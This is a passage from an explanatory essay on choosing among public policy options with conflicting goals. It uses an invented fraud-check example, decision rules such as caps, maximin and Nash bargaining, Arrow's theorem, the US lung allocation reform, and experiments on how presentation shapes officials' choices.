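The agency could also limit each eligible person's risk of a needless check. On average, that risk is 0.3% under C, 1.0% under D, 1.8% under B and 4.5% under A, so a limit of 1.5% would exclude A and B. But to justify a limit of 1.5% rather than 2%, the agency would have to consider how many more wrong claims it could find at 2%, and would again be trading one goal against the other. Some people, such as those who often travel abroad, may also face a much higher risk than the average. If the right belongs to each person, the agency has to apply the limit to them too.

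### Ruling options out

After excluding unacceptable procedures, an agency can narrow the list further without agreeing on an exchange rate. Suppose one official would accept 5 needless checks per wrong claim found and another would accept 8. The first prefers B and the second prefers A, but both rank D third, C fourth and E last. They can therefore discard D, C and E, and need only choose between A and B.

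Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. Judged only on what the two officials agree about, A and B are both maximal and neither is optimal. Sen argues that choosing a maximal option is reasonable, even if further thought will never show it to be the best.

In his own, grimmer example, a man called Ashraf can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. After careful reasoning, Ashraf may be unable to rank the two losses, or even to call them equally bad. He can still be sure that either is less terrible than the destruction of all Iraq. If he can limit the damage to one of the two, he has good reason to do so, whichever it is.

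Some incomplete rankings are only provisional, because the person lacks information or has not finished thinking. Sen says that telling that person to find more information quickly evades the question of what to choose now, while the gaps remain. He cites Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not decide which of two haystacks was better. An agency that kept running E while its officials argued over A and B would be making the same mistake.

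The same reasoning applies to one official who considers any rate from 5 to 8 reasonable. Wang describes a model by Hájek and Rabinowicz in which a person's reasonable rankings are like the members of a jury, and two options are incommensurable when the jurors disagree. This official cannot rank A and B. If A's needless checks stayed at 4,400, A would have to find more than 1,720 wrong claims, an improvement of more than 120, before every rate in her range favoured it over B. A smaller improvement would still leave her unable to rank them, as the small-improvement argument describes.

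This method can eliminate more options when the reasonable rates are closer together. If they ran from 1 to 70, as widely spread as the weights in Nord's health study, it would eliminate none of the five. Even in the favourable case, the officials have to choose between A and B.

### Rules that need no weights

Several rules select an option without asking anyone to weight the goals. All of them depend on some other value judgement.

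**What each rule selects in the invented example**

| Rule | From options A to D | If E joins the list | What somebody must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1,000 eligible people checked | D | D | The level of the cap |
| Floor of 1,500 wrong claims found | A | A | The level of the floor |
| Strict priority for finding wrong claims | A | E | Which goal comes first |
| Strict priority for sparing eligible people | C | C | Which goal comes first |
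| Protecting the worse-served goal | B | A | The ends of each scale |
| Nash bargaining product | B | A | The starting point |

A cap sets an upper limit on one objective, and the agency then picks the option within that limit that does best on the other. If the cap is 1,000 eligible people checked, only C and D qualify, and the agency picks D because it finds more wrong claims. A cap can therefore select an option that no weighted sum can. A floor works the same way but sets a minimum. If the floor is 1,500 wrong claims found, A is the only one of the original four options that qualifies.

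Whoever sets the cap largely makes the choice. Lowering it from 1,000 to 999 changes the result to C, which finds 200 fewer wrong claims, while a cap of 1,800 leads to B. Needless checks count only as a tie-breaker below the cap, so the agency would make hundreds more of them to find one more wrong claim, but once it reaches the cap, no number of wrong claims justifies another needless check. This abrupt change makes sense if exceeding the cap has a real consequence, such as more complaints than the appeals service can handle. Otherwise, an official who already prefers D can use the table to find and propose a cap that selects it. The numbers in the table are forecasts, so an agency with a strict cap needs to know what it will do if it reaches 1,000 needless checks in October.

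Under strict priority, which philosophers call a lexical ranking, the agency does as well as it can on one goal and considers the other only to break ties. If finding wrong claims comes first, the agency chooses A, or E if it becomes available, however many needless checks that adds. If sparing eligible people comes first, it chooses C, but would check nobody if that were allowed. Strict priority also contradicts the premise that the goals have equal standing, because somebody has to put one first.

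The maximin rule protects the worse-served goal by selecting the option whose lower score is highest, with both scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 as before. B scores 0.56 for finding wrong claims and 0.63 for sparing eligible people, so its lower score is 0.56. D's lower score is 0.22, and A's and C's are both 0, so the rule selects B. Maximin resembles John Rawls's principle that society should be arranged to benefit its worst-off members, but protecting the lower-scoring goal may not help the people who are worst off.

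The result depends on the scale. If the agency measures the share of wrong claims found and the share of eligible people left alone, the rule selects A. Each of the four options leaves more than 95% of eligible people alone but finds at most 80% of wrong claims. Every option therefore scores lower on finding wrong claims, so the rule selects the one that finds the most. If E is on the list, the rule selects E instead.

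The bargaining product comes from a theory of negotiation that John Nash published in 1950. Two parties start from what each would get without a deal, and the solution is the agreement that gives the largest product of their gains. In the fraud example, an analyst can treat the goals as the parties and start from the worst result on each, which is 700 wrong claims found and 4,400 eligible people checked. Compared with that starting point, B finds 500 more wrong claims and checks 2,600 fewer eligible people, so its product is 500 × 2,600, or 1,300,000. D's product is 200 × 3,400, or 680,000. A and C each gain nothing on one goal, so their products are zero.

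The product has one clear advantage over a weighted sum, which is that its ranking of the options doesn't depend on the units. If the analyst counts people in thousands, every product shrinks by the same factor. But the ranking depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose the analyst starts from no wrong claims found and 3,000 eligible people checked, and excludes any option that does worse than that on either goal. Option C then has the largest product. If the second figure is 4,000, D has the largest; at 4,400 it is B, and at 98,000 it is A. In a real negotiation, the starting point is what happens if either side walks away. When both goals belong to one agency, there is no such outcome to use, so somebody has to invent the starting point or borrow it from current practice.

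Maximin, the bargaining product and equal weights on the rescaled scores all select B. Their agreement is weaker support for B than it looks, because all three take their reference points from the best or worst options on the same list. Adding E to that list makes all three select A.

### Goals as voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once when there are three or more options. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into a complete and consistent collective ranking. It must rank X above Y if every voter does. The order of X and Y must depend only on how voters rank those two, and no single voter may always get their way.

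The theorem also applies to a decision with several goals if each goal is treated as a voter. The order from best to worst is A, B, D, C by wrong claims found and C, D, B, A by eligible people spared. The second order is the reverse of the first, so every pair of options is tied if the goals have equal weight and only the order counts.

A new option might find 1,100 wrong claims and check 2,000 eligible people. B dominates this option, so B must rank above it. But the new option ties with A, because A finds more wrong claims but also checks more eligible people, and B ties with A too. In a consistent ranking, two options that are each equal to A must be equal to each other, so B cannot also rank above the new option. This contradiction has the same structure as the small-improvement argument.

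Each method drops one of Arrow's conditions or uses information that isn't in the rankings. Strict priority lets one goal override all the others. Sen's approach allows an incomplete ranking. With rescaling, the order of A and B can depend on whether E is on the list. Caps, floors and exchange rates each add a number that the rankings don't contain.

One objection is that Arrow's theorem discards too much information by using only rankings. An agency knows that A finds 400 more wrong claims than B, while a ranking records only that A finds more. The objection is fair, but the additional information helps only if somebody relates the two goals' scales, for instance by setting an exchange rate or a common starting point. The theorem shows that an agency cannot avoid this comparison by combining the rankings that each goal produces, though it does not show that every exchange rate is wrong.

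When each goal gets one vote, adding goals makes the result easier to manipulate, because whoever decides which goals count as separate is in effect setting the weights. For example, ranking the options by staff time gives C, D, B, A, the same order as ranking them by how well they spare eligible people, because options with more needless checks also have more checks overall. If staff time were added as a third goal, C would beat every other option by two votes to one.

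### Judgement before, during or after the search

People can exercise judgement before an analyst computes the options, while the search is under way, or after the analyst has found the frontier.

Designers of self-driving cars choose the weights in advance. As Wang describes, the car's planning software chooses a path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. Deciding in advance is necessary when a system must act within a fraction of a second. It also makes it harder for an official to choose a rule because she likes the option it selects. But she may not know what her rule will require. She might set a floor of 1,500 wrong claims without knowing that it means checking 4,400 eligible people, while a floor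 of 1,200 would mean checking 1,800.

When judgement enters during the search, the analyst proposes an option, the official responds, and the analyst revises it. The analyst might begin with B. If the official says that 1,800 needless checks are too many, the analyst offers D, which makes 1,000 but finds 300 fewer wrong claims. The official may accept D or ask for something in between. The analyst computes only the options the official might want, and the official learns what is possible as she goes. But her final choice may depend on the first option she sees. An official who started from A might see B as a large enough improvement and stop there, without seeing D.

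Wang illustrates judgement after the search with a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing organs over longer distances gives the sickest patients fairer access across regions, but it increases transport time and the risk to the organ. The researchers used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of policies. For each one, they recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance, and how transplants were distributed by severity of illness. They identified the policies that no other policy dominated and left the choice among them to policymakers.

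Policymakers who choose at this stage can see what they would give up for each gain. But they can still pick a favourite option and then look for a principle to justify it. Researchers will also have made some judgements already by deciding which outcomes to record, and the frontier leaves out any burden they didn't measure.

An agency can divide the work between these stages. It could forbid staff to stop anyone's payments before examining the evidence, ask the analyst to compute the frontier only from systems that comply with that ban, and let the accountable decision-maker choose the threshold after seeing the results.

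## What should the decision-maker be shown?

When the accountable decision-maker makes her judgement after the search for options, she sees only what the analyst shows her. She rarely has time to rerun the model, so the analyst can narrow her choice just by selecting the options, units and comparisons. A fair presentation includes what each option would do to people, how sure the agency is of those effects, and which part of the decision only she can make.

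### What belongs on the page

A handful of options is enough if they cover the range. Current practice should be among them even if another option dominates it, because the decision-maker will have to justify either keeping it or changing it. The analyst can drop any other dominated option. Leaving out an undominated one, such as option E, is a value judgement, so the analyst should mention the omission.

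The decision-maker should see results as counts of people and claims, next to the size of each group. Option A checks 2,600 more eligible people than option B, a difference that sounds minor when the results are given as 95.5% and 98.2% of eligible people not checked. The decision-maker should also see the exchange rate between neighbouring options, which is how much of one objective is given up for a gain in the other.

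Severity needs its own row, because a count of needless checks does not capture it. The distribution of the burden also needs a row, because a low average can hide a group that staff check far more often than others. Forecasts should include ranges. The page should also mention any change that might ease the conflict, such as better data. Otherwise, the decision-maker may accept a drawback that she could have asked staff to avoid.

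### One page for options A to D

Suppose the agency now runs option D. The consequence table below has the options in columns, the objectives in rows and a predicted result in each cell. The example also assumes that staff can complete 2,000 checks promptly, that everyone beyond that number waits more than two weeks for their money, and that 10,000 of the 98,000 eligible people are disabled.

**Four ways to run the fraud check, per 100,000 claims (invented data, ranges in brackets)**

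| | C | D (present practice) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims found, out of 2,000 | 700 (640–760) | 900 | 1,200 (1,100–1,300) | 1,600 (1,450–1,750) |
| Eligible people checked, out of 98,000 | 300 (240–360) | 1,000 | 1,800 (1,700–1,900) | 4,400 (4,250–4,550) |
| Additional eligible people checked per additional wrong claim found, compared with the column to the left | – | 3.5 (2.5–5.4) | 2.7 (1.8–4.5) | 6.5 (4.5–11) |
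| Eligible people who wait more than two weeks | 0 | 0 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Checked out of every 1,000 eligible people: disabled / not disabled | 12 / 2 | 30 / 8 | 48 / 15 | 88 / 40 |

The covering note might read:

> The agency now runs option D, and we are asking you to decide whether to keep it. Moving to B would find 300 more wrong claims and check 800 more eligible people, and 600 eligible people would wait more than two weeks for their money. Moving from B to A would find another 400 wrong claims and check another 2,600 eligible people. Moving from D to C would spare 700 eligible people a check and miss 200 more wrong claims. The figures for D are last year's results and the others are forecasts. We are least sure about A, which differs most from what we do now. More staff would shorten the waits under A and B. Looking at payroll records before we contact anyone might spare eligible people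 under every option, but we don't know how many wrong claims it would miss. We could find out with a three-month trial. We cannot tell from our data how many needless checks it is worth making to find one more wrong claim, so we leave that judgement to you. We chose to treat two weeks as a serious wait, to compare disabled people with everyone else, and to leave out an option that finds 1,800 wrong claims by checking 18,200 eligible people. We have no figures for stress, or for how we treat people whose wrong claims were honest mistakes.

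The exchange rates are much less certain than the counts behind them, because each rate divides one difference by another and modest errors in the counts become large errors in the rate. The forecast of wrong claims found under A could be out by about 9% either way, but the rate for moving from B to A could be anything from 4.5 to 11. The ranges allow only for errors in the option further from present practice, so the true range for the move from B to A is wider. An official willing to accept 8 needless checks per wrong claim found would prefer A on the central forecast but could not be confident that it was better than B.

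The last row gives rates for both groups so that they can be compared by ratio and by difference. Under C, disabled people are six times as likely as others to face a needless check, but the gap is only 10 people in every 1,000. Under A, they are about twice as likely, and the gap is 48 in every 1,000. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) models agencies that give out a scarce resource in strict order of priority. It shows that the ratio between two groups' chances of receiving the resource can grow without limit as the resource becomes scarcer. A fraud threshold allocates checks in the same way, so an agency that raises its threshold to spare people may shrink the gap between groups but increase the ratio. An analyst who reported only one of these measures could make the same change look fairer or less fair.

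If an analyst replaced the whole table with a line of combined scores, such as the equally weighted totals on rescaled results, the decision-maker would see that B beats D by 0.14, which has no unit. The scores would hide that this ranking is based on accepting 4.6 needless checks for each wrong claim found, that B creates a backlog, and that A and C, which tie, differ by 900 wrong claims found and 4,100 needless checks.

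Combined scores are still useful, but the decision-maker also needs the full table. *Evaluate Options* (Phillips, 2026) applies scoring and weighting to cases as different as a women's shampoo and the harms of misusing drugs. Nobody can take in a table of twenty options and a dozen criteria, so a score helps to find the options that deserve a closer look. A decision-maker who has set her own weights can also use the score to check whether her preferred option is consistent with them.

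### Even swaps

*Even Swaps* (Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, 2020) gives a way to work through a consequence table without assigning weights. *Making Decisions*, a set of Carnegie Mellon University course slides, breaks the method into three steps: drawing up the table, eliminating dominated options, and making even swaps. Aalto University's *Smart Choices* defines an even swap as making two options equal on one attribute and compensating for the change on another. Once two options are equal on an objective, the decision-maker can ignore it when comparing them.

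Suppose she is comparing B with D, and cares about wrong claims found, needless checks and long waits. She first asks how many fewer wrong claims a version of B with no waits could find and still be as good as the real B. She decides on 150. She then asks the same question about cutting B's needless checks from 1,800 to 1,000, and decides on 200.

**Two even swaps**

| | Wrong claims found | Eligible people checked | Eligible people who wait more than two weeks |
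|---|---|---|---|
| D | 900 | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | 1,200 | 1,800 | 600 |
| B after the first swap | 1,050 | 1,800 | 0 |
| B after the second swap | 850 | 1,000 | 0 |

She considers the final version of B as good as the real one. D dominates that version because it finds 50 more wrong claims and matches it on everything else, so she should prefer D to B. If she values waits and checks at the same rates throughout, D also beats A and C. Counting the waits separately lets D win.

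An even swap still implies an exchange rate. She has accepted four needless checks, or four long waits, for each wrong claim found. But she has judged specific quantities in a choice between two real options, which is easier to explain than a weight of 0.5. Her two answers also don't need to be precise, since D beats B whenever they add up to more than 300.

The method is harder to use when the decision-maker cannot name a single amount. An official who regards B and D as unranked might say that the two changes are worth between 200 and 400 wrong claims, and the swap would then not settle the choice. The example also leaves out the difference in treatment between disabled people and others. Some decision-makers would refuse to offset unequal treatment with any number of wrong claims found, and would have to set a limit on it instead.

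### Frontiers in American lung allocation

The liver study by Bertsimas and colleagues ended with a set of undominated policies. Bertsimas was also on a team that helped rewrite the American rules for donated lungs, and this time policymakers chose a policy and put it into effect. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, describes how.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees American transplants, decided in 2018 to rank patients for each organ by a weighted sum. For lungs, the score has six parts: urgency, expected survival after a transplant, closeness to the donor hospital, biological traits that make a match difficult, being under 18, and having donated an organ. Federal rules require the network to place organs efficiently and to reach the neediest patients over as wide an area as feasible, and these aims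 conflict when the sickest patient is far away.

The network's committees had usually designed policies by trial and error, simulating a few sets of rules and adjusting them. For kidneys this took a decade and more than 30 simulated options. The lung team worked backwards from the results that policymakers wanted:

1. It began with a simulator that replayed two years of records, covering 6,546 patients and 3,326 lungs from 2009 to 2011.
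2. It simulated 10,000 random sets of weights, 20 times each.
3. Because the simulator was slow, it fitted simpler equations that predicted the simulator's results from the weights.
4. It used these equations to search for the policy with the fewest deaths on the waiting list at each limit on transport distance. It excluded policies that widened existing gaps in transplant rates between blood types or height groups.

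The chart plotted deaths on the waiting list against the median distance that lungs travelled. The team labelled points with the weight given to closeness and marked the existing policy, which was dominated. The curve bent at a weight of about 10%, where the median distance was about 175 nautical miles. At lower weights, lungs travelled further but few additional deaths were prevented. The 10% policy had about 118 fewer deaths than the existing policy over the two simulated years, a fall of roughly 20%.

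*Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2023), by the same team, describes a dashboard that let people without technical training set targets, such as a maximum distance, and see within seconds which weights would best meet them. UNOS, the contractor that ran the network, had translated the old policy into the new points system by inferring its priorities from thousands of past rankings. This gave the designers a baseline in the same terms as the new options.

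A committee of volunteer clinicians and patients saw the results in March 2021. The national transplant registry, SRTR, then tested weights of 10%, 15% and 20% on more recent patients and confirmed that the benefits tailed off. The committee proposed 10%, invited public comments and sent the plan to OPTN's board, which approved it in December 2021. The policy took effect in March 2023.

OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* compares the policy's first year with the year before. For every 100 patient-years of waiting, transplants rose from 281 to 327, and the number of patients who died or became too sick for a transplant fell from 24 to 17. A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the change the policy caused, but the direction matches the forecast.

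The forecast of distance was far too low. The median rose from 192 to 385 nautical miles, more than twice the 175 the committee saw on the team's chart. SRTR reports that the share of transplants involving 500 miles or more went from under 15% to over half. SRTR's own simulations had pointed to longer distances. The team had warned that the simulator assumed doctors would go on accepting and declining organs as before, which may explain part of the error. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* (Shin, Tunc and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator, last updated in 2015, as outdated.

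A second error meant that patients with type O blood received fewer transplants than expected. According to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating*, the network discovered in July 2023 that the modelling behind the policy had not screened out incompatible blood types. The committee had used a chart of simulated transplant rates to help justify a weight of only 5% for blood type, and if the error affected that chart too, it made a low weight look safer than it was. After a correction in September 2023, the rate for type O patients rose from 218 to 263 transplants per 100 patient-years, close to its earlier level. Two years later, OPTN (2025) found that transplant rates were higher than before the reform for every blood type, but had risen least for type O.

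The weights are still disputed. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, has opposed a plan to shift points from biological factors to travel efficiency. It cites modelling discussed by the lung committee as evidence that more patients would die waiting for a transplant. Both sides had figures from the frontier to argue about, but those figures could not permanently settle how much travel efficiency should count against patients' lives.

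### What official guidance recommends

The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), written for the heads of American transport agencies, accepts that there is no single answer to which goals a public body should put first. It mostly offers advice on process: leaders should give opposing sides equal access to information and equal time to make their case, look for the assumptions behind each position, state openly how they will set priorities, and notice which side keeps losing. Three small moves towards more checks can add up to a large one that nobody chose, so a benefits agency could apply the last point by adding a line to the covering note on how each goal fared in earlier decisions.

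The guide also advises leaders to agree on top priorities with stakeholders at the start and to refer back to those priorities when objectives compete. This advice is less useful when the two competing objectives are both top priorities.

The supplement to the UK Treasury's Green Book advises analysts to test the weights. When they do, they should tell the decision-maker the weights at which the top-ranked option changes. For options A to D, judged on the two original goals, the top-ranked option changes at 3 and 6.5 needless checks per wrong claim found. She can then judge which range her own view falls into without settling on an exact rate.

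### Should the analyst recommend an option?

The lung team drew the frontier and also recommended weights, and the committee adopted its advice on closeness, children and biological traits. Some of this advice needed little moral judgement. For example, an early analysis by UNOS had suggested a weight of 30% for patients under 18, but the team found that children's transplant rates levelled off at a weight of 15% to 20%. A higher weight would have taken priority from other patients and done little for children.

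The 10% weight on closeness was a different kind of recommendation. The curve bends where additional travel starts to save fewer lives, but somebody still has to decide whether those lives justify the travel. The benefits agency's frontier has a similar bend at B, where the exchange rate jumps from 2.7 to 6.5. An analyst might recommend B because of the bend, but an official willing to accept 8 needless checks would still be right to choose A. A sharper bend makes the recommendation safer because people with a wider range of exchange rates would choose the same option.

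Recommendations save time for an official who makes dozens of decisions a week and cannot study every table, while the analyst may have spent months on this decision. Analysts also form opinions unasked. If an analyst has nowhere to state her opinion, it may influence which options she lists or how she describes them, which is harder for others to notice. If she writes a recommendation and gives her reasons, others can challenge it. The lung committee's proposal, for instance, went through independent simulations and public comment before the board voted.

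The objection is that a recommendation can settle the value question before the accountable person has considered it. "We recommend B" looks like a technical finding. A busy official may approve it without noticing that she has accepted a particular exchange rate between the objectives, and she will have to answer for a judgement somebody else made. The analyst may be no better able than she is to judge what a stopped payment means to a family, and the public usually cannot hold the analyst to account. The same concern arises when the adviser is an AI system.

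Involving the decision-maker earlier can reduce the problem. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* suggests that the analyst work with an accountable decision-maker and a group of key players to build a model that represents everyone's concerns. The value judgements then come from the people responsible for them, but this takes more of their time, which a recommendation was meant to save.

A conditional recommendation leaves the judgement about the trade-off to the official. The analyst can write: "If you would accept five needless checks to find one more wrong claim, and the waits under B do not change your mind, choose B." The official can reject the condition without disputing the arithmetic. If the official also wants the analyst's opinion, the analyst can give it after the table, under her name and with the exchange rate she has assumed.

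## Does the way a trade-off is shown change what people choose?

Experiments show that presentation changes how well people understand a trade-off and how strongly they respond to the size of an effect. Analysts who draw up consequence tables assume that layout also affects the decision, but the evidence for this is weaker. Few studies have asked people to choose between systems whose goals conflict, and one that varied only the wording found no clear effect on the choice. Most participants have been students or online panel members who would not be held accountable for the result.

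### Letting people move the threshold

*Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is the closest study to the fraud example. They rebuilt a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using American records published by the newsroom ProPublica, and added two controls. One moves the threshold, and the other picks a point on the frontier between total errors and disparity, which they defined as the gap between two groups in the number of wrong predictions of one kind. In the data for African American and white defendants, cutting the disparity from 158 to 21 raised total errors from 1,253 to 1,651, or about 2.9 more errors for each point of disparity removed. The screen shows the four outcomes of a prediction either as a grid of coloured dots or as sentences with counts.

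The researchers randomly assigned 286 online workers to the grid, the text or no interface at all, and then tested their understanding. People with no interface answered 37% of the questions about trade-offs correctly, compared with 56% for those who had the grid and 66% for those who had the text. The difference between grid and text could be due to chance.

But the three groups rated their own understanding about the same, even though one had seen nothing and another had explored the trade-off. So an analyst shouldn't rely on an official's assurance that she understands a table. It would be safer to ask her how many more eligible people the agency would check if it moved from option B to option A.

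People who saw the same frontier made different choices. About 29% of those who used an interface picked the middle threshold, which minimised total errors, in effect giving equal weights to raw counts. The others chose thresholds on both sides of it. When the choice was between disparity and total errors, 22% picked the lowest disparity and 17% the fewest errors.

Yu and colleagues recorded choices only from people who had used an interface, so their experiment cannot show whether the display changed anyone's choices. They did not test the tool with designers, its intended users. Six experts in criminal justice and public policy used it without difficulty, but one could more easily imagine the public learning from it than policymakers sitting in a room using it.

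The display also affected trust. After using an interface, 22% of people trusted the predictions more and 25% trusted them less. One of those who lost trust said researchers could adjust the settings to get almost any result they wanted. An agency that publishes its frontier should expect some people to react this way, and they will be right that the results depend on the settings.

### Accuracy rates and error rates

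Hunsicker, König and Langer tested whether people choose differently between AI systems when they see error rates (wrong in 5% of cases) instead of accuracy rates (right in 95%). In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), they asked 468 people on the online platform Prolific to imagine selecting an AI system for medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. System A was 75% accurate and fully transparent, B was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and C was 95% accurate but not transparent. Half the participants saw accuracy rates and the others saw error rates.

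The researchers expected error rates to push people towards the most accurate system, because people tend to dislike losses more than they like equal gains. They found no clear effect. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 0.81 times as high with accuracy rates as with error rates (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.14), which is consistent with either no effect or a moderate effect in the expected direction. The field mattered more, with the odds of favouring accuracy between 1.7 and 1.9 times as high in medicine as in the other three fields.

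The wording did change what people thought of the system they had chosen. Those who saw accuracy rates rated its competence 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale, and their trust in it 0.18 points higher. An agency that describes its fraud model by its accuracy rate might choose the same model but monitor it less closely. The study did not test whether monitoring changed, and its participants spent about seven minutes on an imaginary purchase.

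### Making the size of an effect easier to judge

*Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022) provides better evidence about officials. It studied 191 American federal employees from 22 agencies whose jobs involve producing or using evidence about government programmes. Each official read about six invented programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would fund each one. The researchers varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the final outcome or only a step towards it. They multiplied these together to get the programme's impact in person-years. The strongest version of each programme had 1,000 times the impact of the weakest.

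Elasticity measures how strongly the officials' valuations responded to impact. At an elasticity of 1, they would have valued a programme with ten times the impact ten times as much. Their elasticity was 0.33, so they valued it only about twice as much. They responded even less to the number of people reached, valuing a programme only about 70% more when it reached ten times as many people.

Toma and Bell then tried two aids. One put two versions of the same programme side by side. The other was a calculator that showed, next to each possible cost, the annual cost per person helped. The calculator used only figures the officials already had. The researchers repeated the experiment with 500 members of the public and also gave them both aids together.

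**How many times as much people would pay for 1,000 times the impact (calculated from Toma and Bell's elasticities)**

| Presentation | Federal employees | General public |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 10 | 4 |
| Two versions side by side | 60 | 25 |
| Calculator | 38 | 14 |
| Both aids together | – | 65 |

These multiples assume that value rises at a steady rate, which fits the side-by-side results only roughly. Officials distinguished the strongest version from its weaker partner more than they distinguished weak versions from each other. Both aids worked mainly by lowering how much officials valued weak programmes. Officials who had used an aid were no more sensitive to impact when they next judged a programme without one, so an agency would have to provide the comparison every time.

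Like the calculator, the row of exchange rates in a consequence table saves the reader arithmetic by dividing one available figure by another. Both also contain a value judgement. The calculator treats helping one person for ten years as equal to helping ten people for one year, and an exchange rate treats every needless check as equally bad.

In each side-by-side pair in the experiment, one version matched the other on two features and beat it on the third, so officials did not face a conflict between goals. The results show that comparison helps officials notice how large a benefit is, but not how they would weigh that benefit against a burden on somebody else. The programmes were also hypothetical, and only 13% of the officials invited took part. In *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, the Office of Evaluation Sciences nevertheless suggests that officials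 make several funding decisions together on one day. The office, which ran the survey within the American government, thinks this would make them respond more to impact.

*What policymakers want* (2026) uses a task closer to a real choice. Its participants compare two programmes in tables and say which, if either, they would recommend for a pilot or for full use. The researchers vary what the tables contain, such as the number of people in an evaluation or whether costs appear. This design can isolate the influence of each row, but it doesn't compare tables with other layouts.

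### Options seen together or one at a time

People can prefer one of two options when they see both together and the other when they see each alone. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews many examples. In one, participants imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When participants saw both, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable, since it paid them more. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher.

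In another experiment, people said what salary they would offer a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the language the job required and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one ($33,200 against $31,200). When each person saw only one candidate, the one with good grades received higher offers ($32,700 against $26,800).

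Hsee's explanation is that some facts are hard to judge alone. A grade average of 4.9 out of 5 is clearly good, but 70 programs means little until you learn that another candidate has written 10. Comparing options therefore gives hard-to-judge facts more influence. An official who saw only option A could tell that finding 1,600 of 2,000 wrong claims was a good result, but she might not know whether 4,400 needless checks was a lot until she saw that B made 1,800. If the explanation holds for fraud checks, the burden on eligible people will count for more in a table of options than in a proposal for a single system.

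Much of this evidence comes from students. Hsee (1996), in *The evaluability hypothesis*, first tested the explanation in four experiments with college students. Attempts to repeat such work have had uneven results:

- Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"*, repeated experiments in which people who saw one option at a time valued the smaller one more highly. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference summary of the work, gives effects of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, against 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. Support was weaker for the less surprising half of the finding, that people who see both options favour the larger.
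- *Did I Buy the Right Gadget* (2024) repeated a study of technology purchases. Preferences reversed when both features of a product were hard to judge, but not when one was hard and the other easy. The original study had found the opposite.

It is therefore fairly safe to say that seeing options together can change a preference, and less safe to predict when it will.

Comparing options does not always lead to a better preference. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that people who compare two amounts overestimate how much the difference will matter to someone who experiences only one of them. For instance, people who compared selling 80 copies of a book with selling 160 predicted too large a difference in happiness. A later replication reproduced that result, although a database of replications lists the replication's overall outcome as mixed.

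Officials see every option, but each claimant experiences only one. A three-day delay may look much worse than a one-day delay when the figures are side by side. A family with savings may barely notice the difference, while another family may miss a rent payment. Officials learn more about these effects from evidence of what happened to claimants than from their own reaction to the figures.

### Percentages and counts

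Professionals also respond to the way a risk is expressed. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient who might become violent. Those told how many out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act were more likely to refuse the discharge than those given the same risk as a percentage. The researchers think a count makes people picture the violent patients.

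An analyst can make a table favor one goal without changing any facts by giving one result as a count and the other as a percentage. "Finds 60% of wrong claims and needlessly checks 1,800 people" makes the burden vivid and leaves the benefit abstract, while "finds 1,200 wrong claims and needlessly checks 1.8% of eligible people" does the reverse. Both goals should have the same format. Yu and colleagues used counts because they thought non-experts would follow them more easily, and Hunsicker and colleagues gave both percentages and counts, but neither study tested whether the format made a difference.

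### Middle options, decoys and present practice

The other options on a list affect how attractive each one looks. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) found that people choosing between products were more likely to pick an option when it lay between two extremes. In the fraud example, adding E makes A look moderate, although A is the most intrusive of the original four options. E would then help A both because readers tend to prefer compromises and because rescaling the scores favours A.

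Neither study of algorithmic systems shows that people strongly favour an option because it is in the middle. Judging by the average and spread of choices in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, about a third of participants picked each of the three systems. The middle threshold was popular among Yu and colleagues' participants, but it also minimised errors, so they may have chosen it for that reason. Neither team measured the effect directly, which would have required varying the list of options.

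A dominated option can also change the choice. Huber, Payne and Puto showed in 1982 that when people are choosing between two options, adding a third that is clearly worse than one of them, but not clearly worse than the other, makes people more likely to choose the one that beats it. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that this effect appears mainly when people read the options' qualities as numbers, and tends to disappear when they see pictures or try the products. There is good reason to keep present practice in a consequence table even when another option dominates it, but because the table consists of numbers, this may make the dominating option look better.

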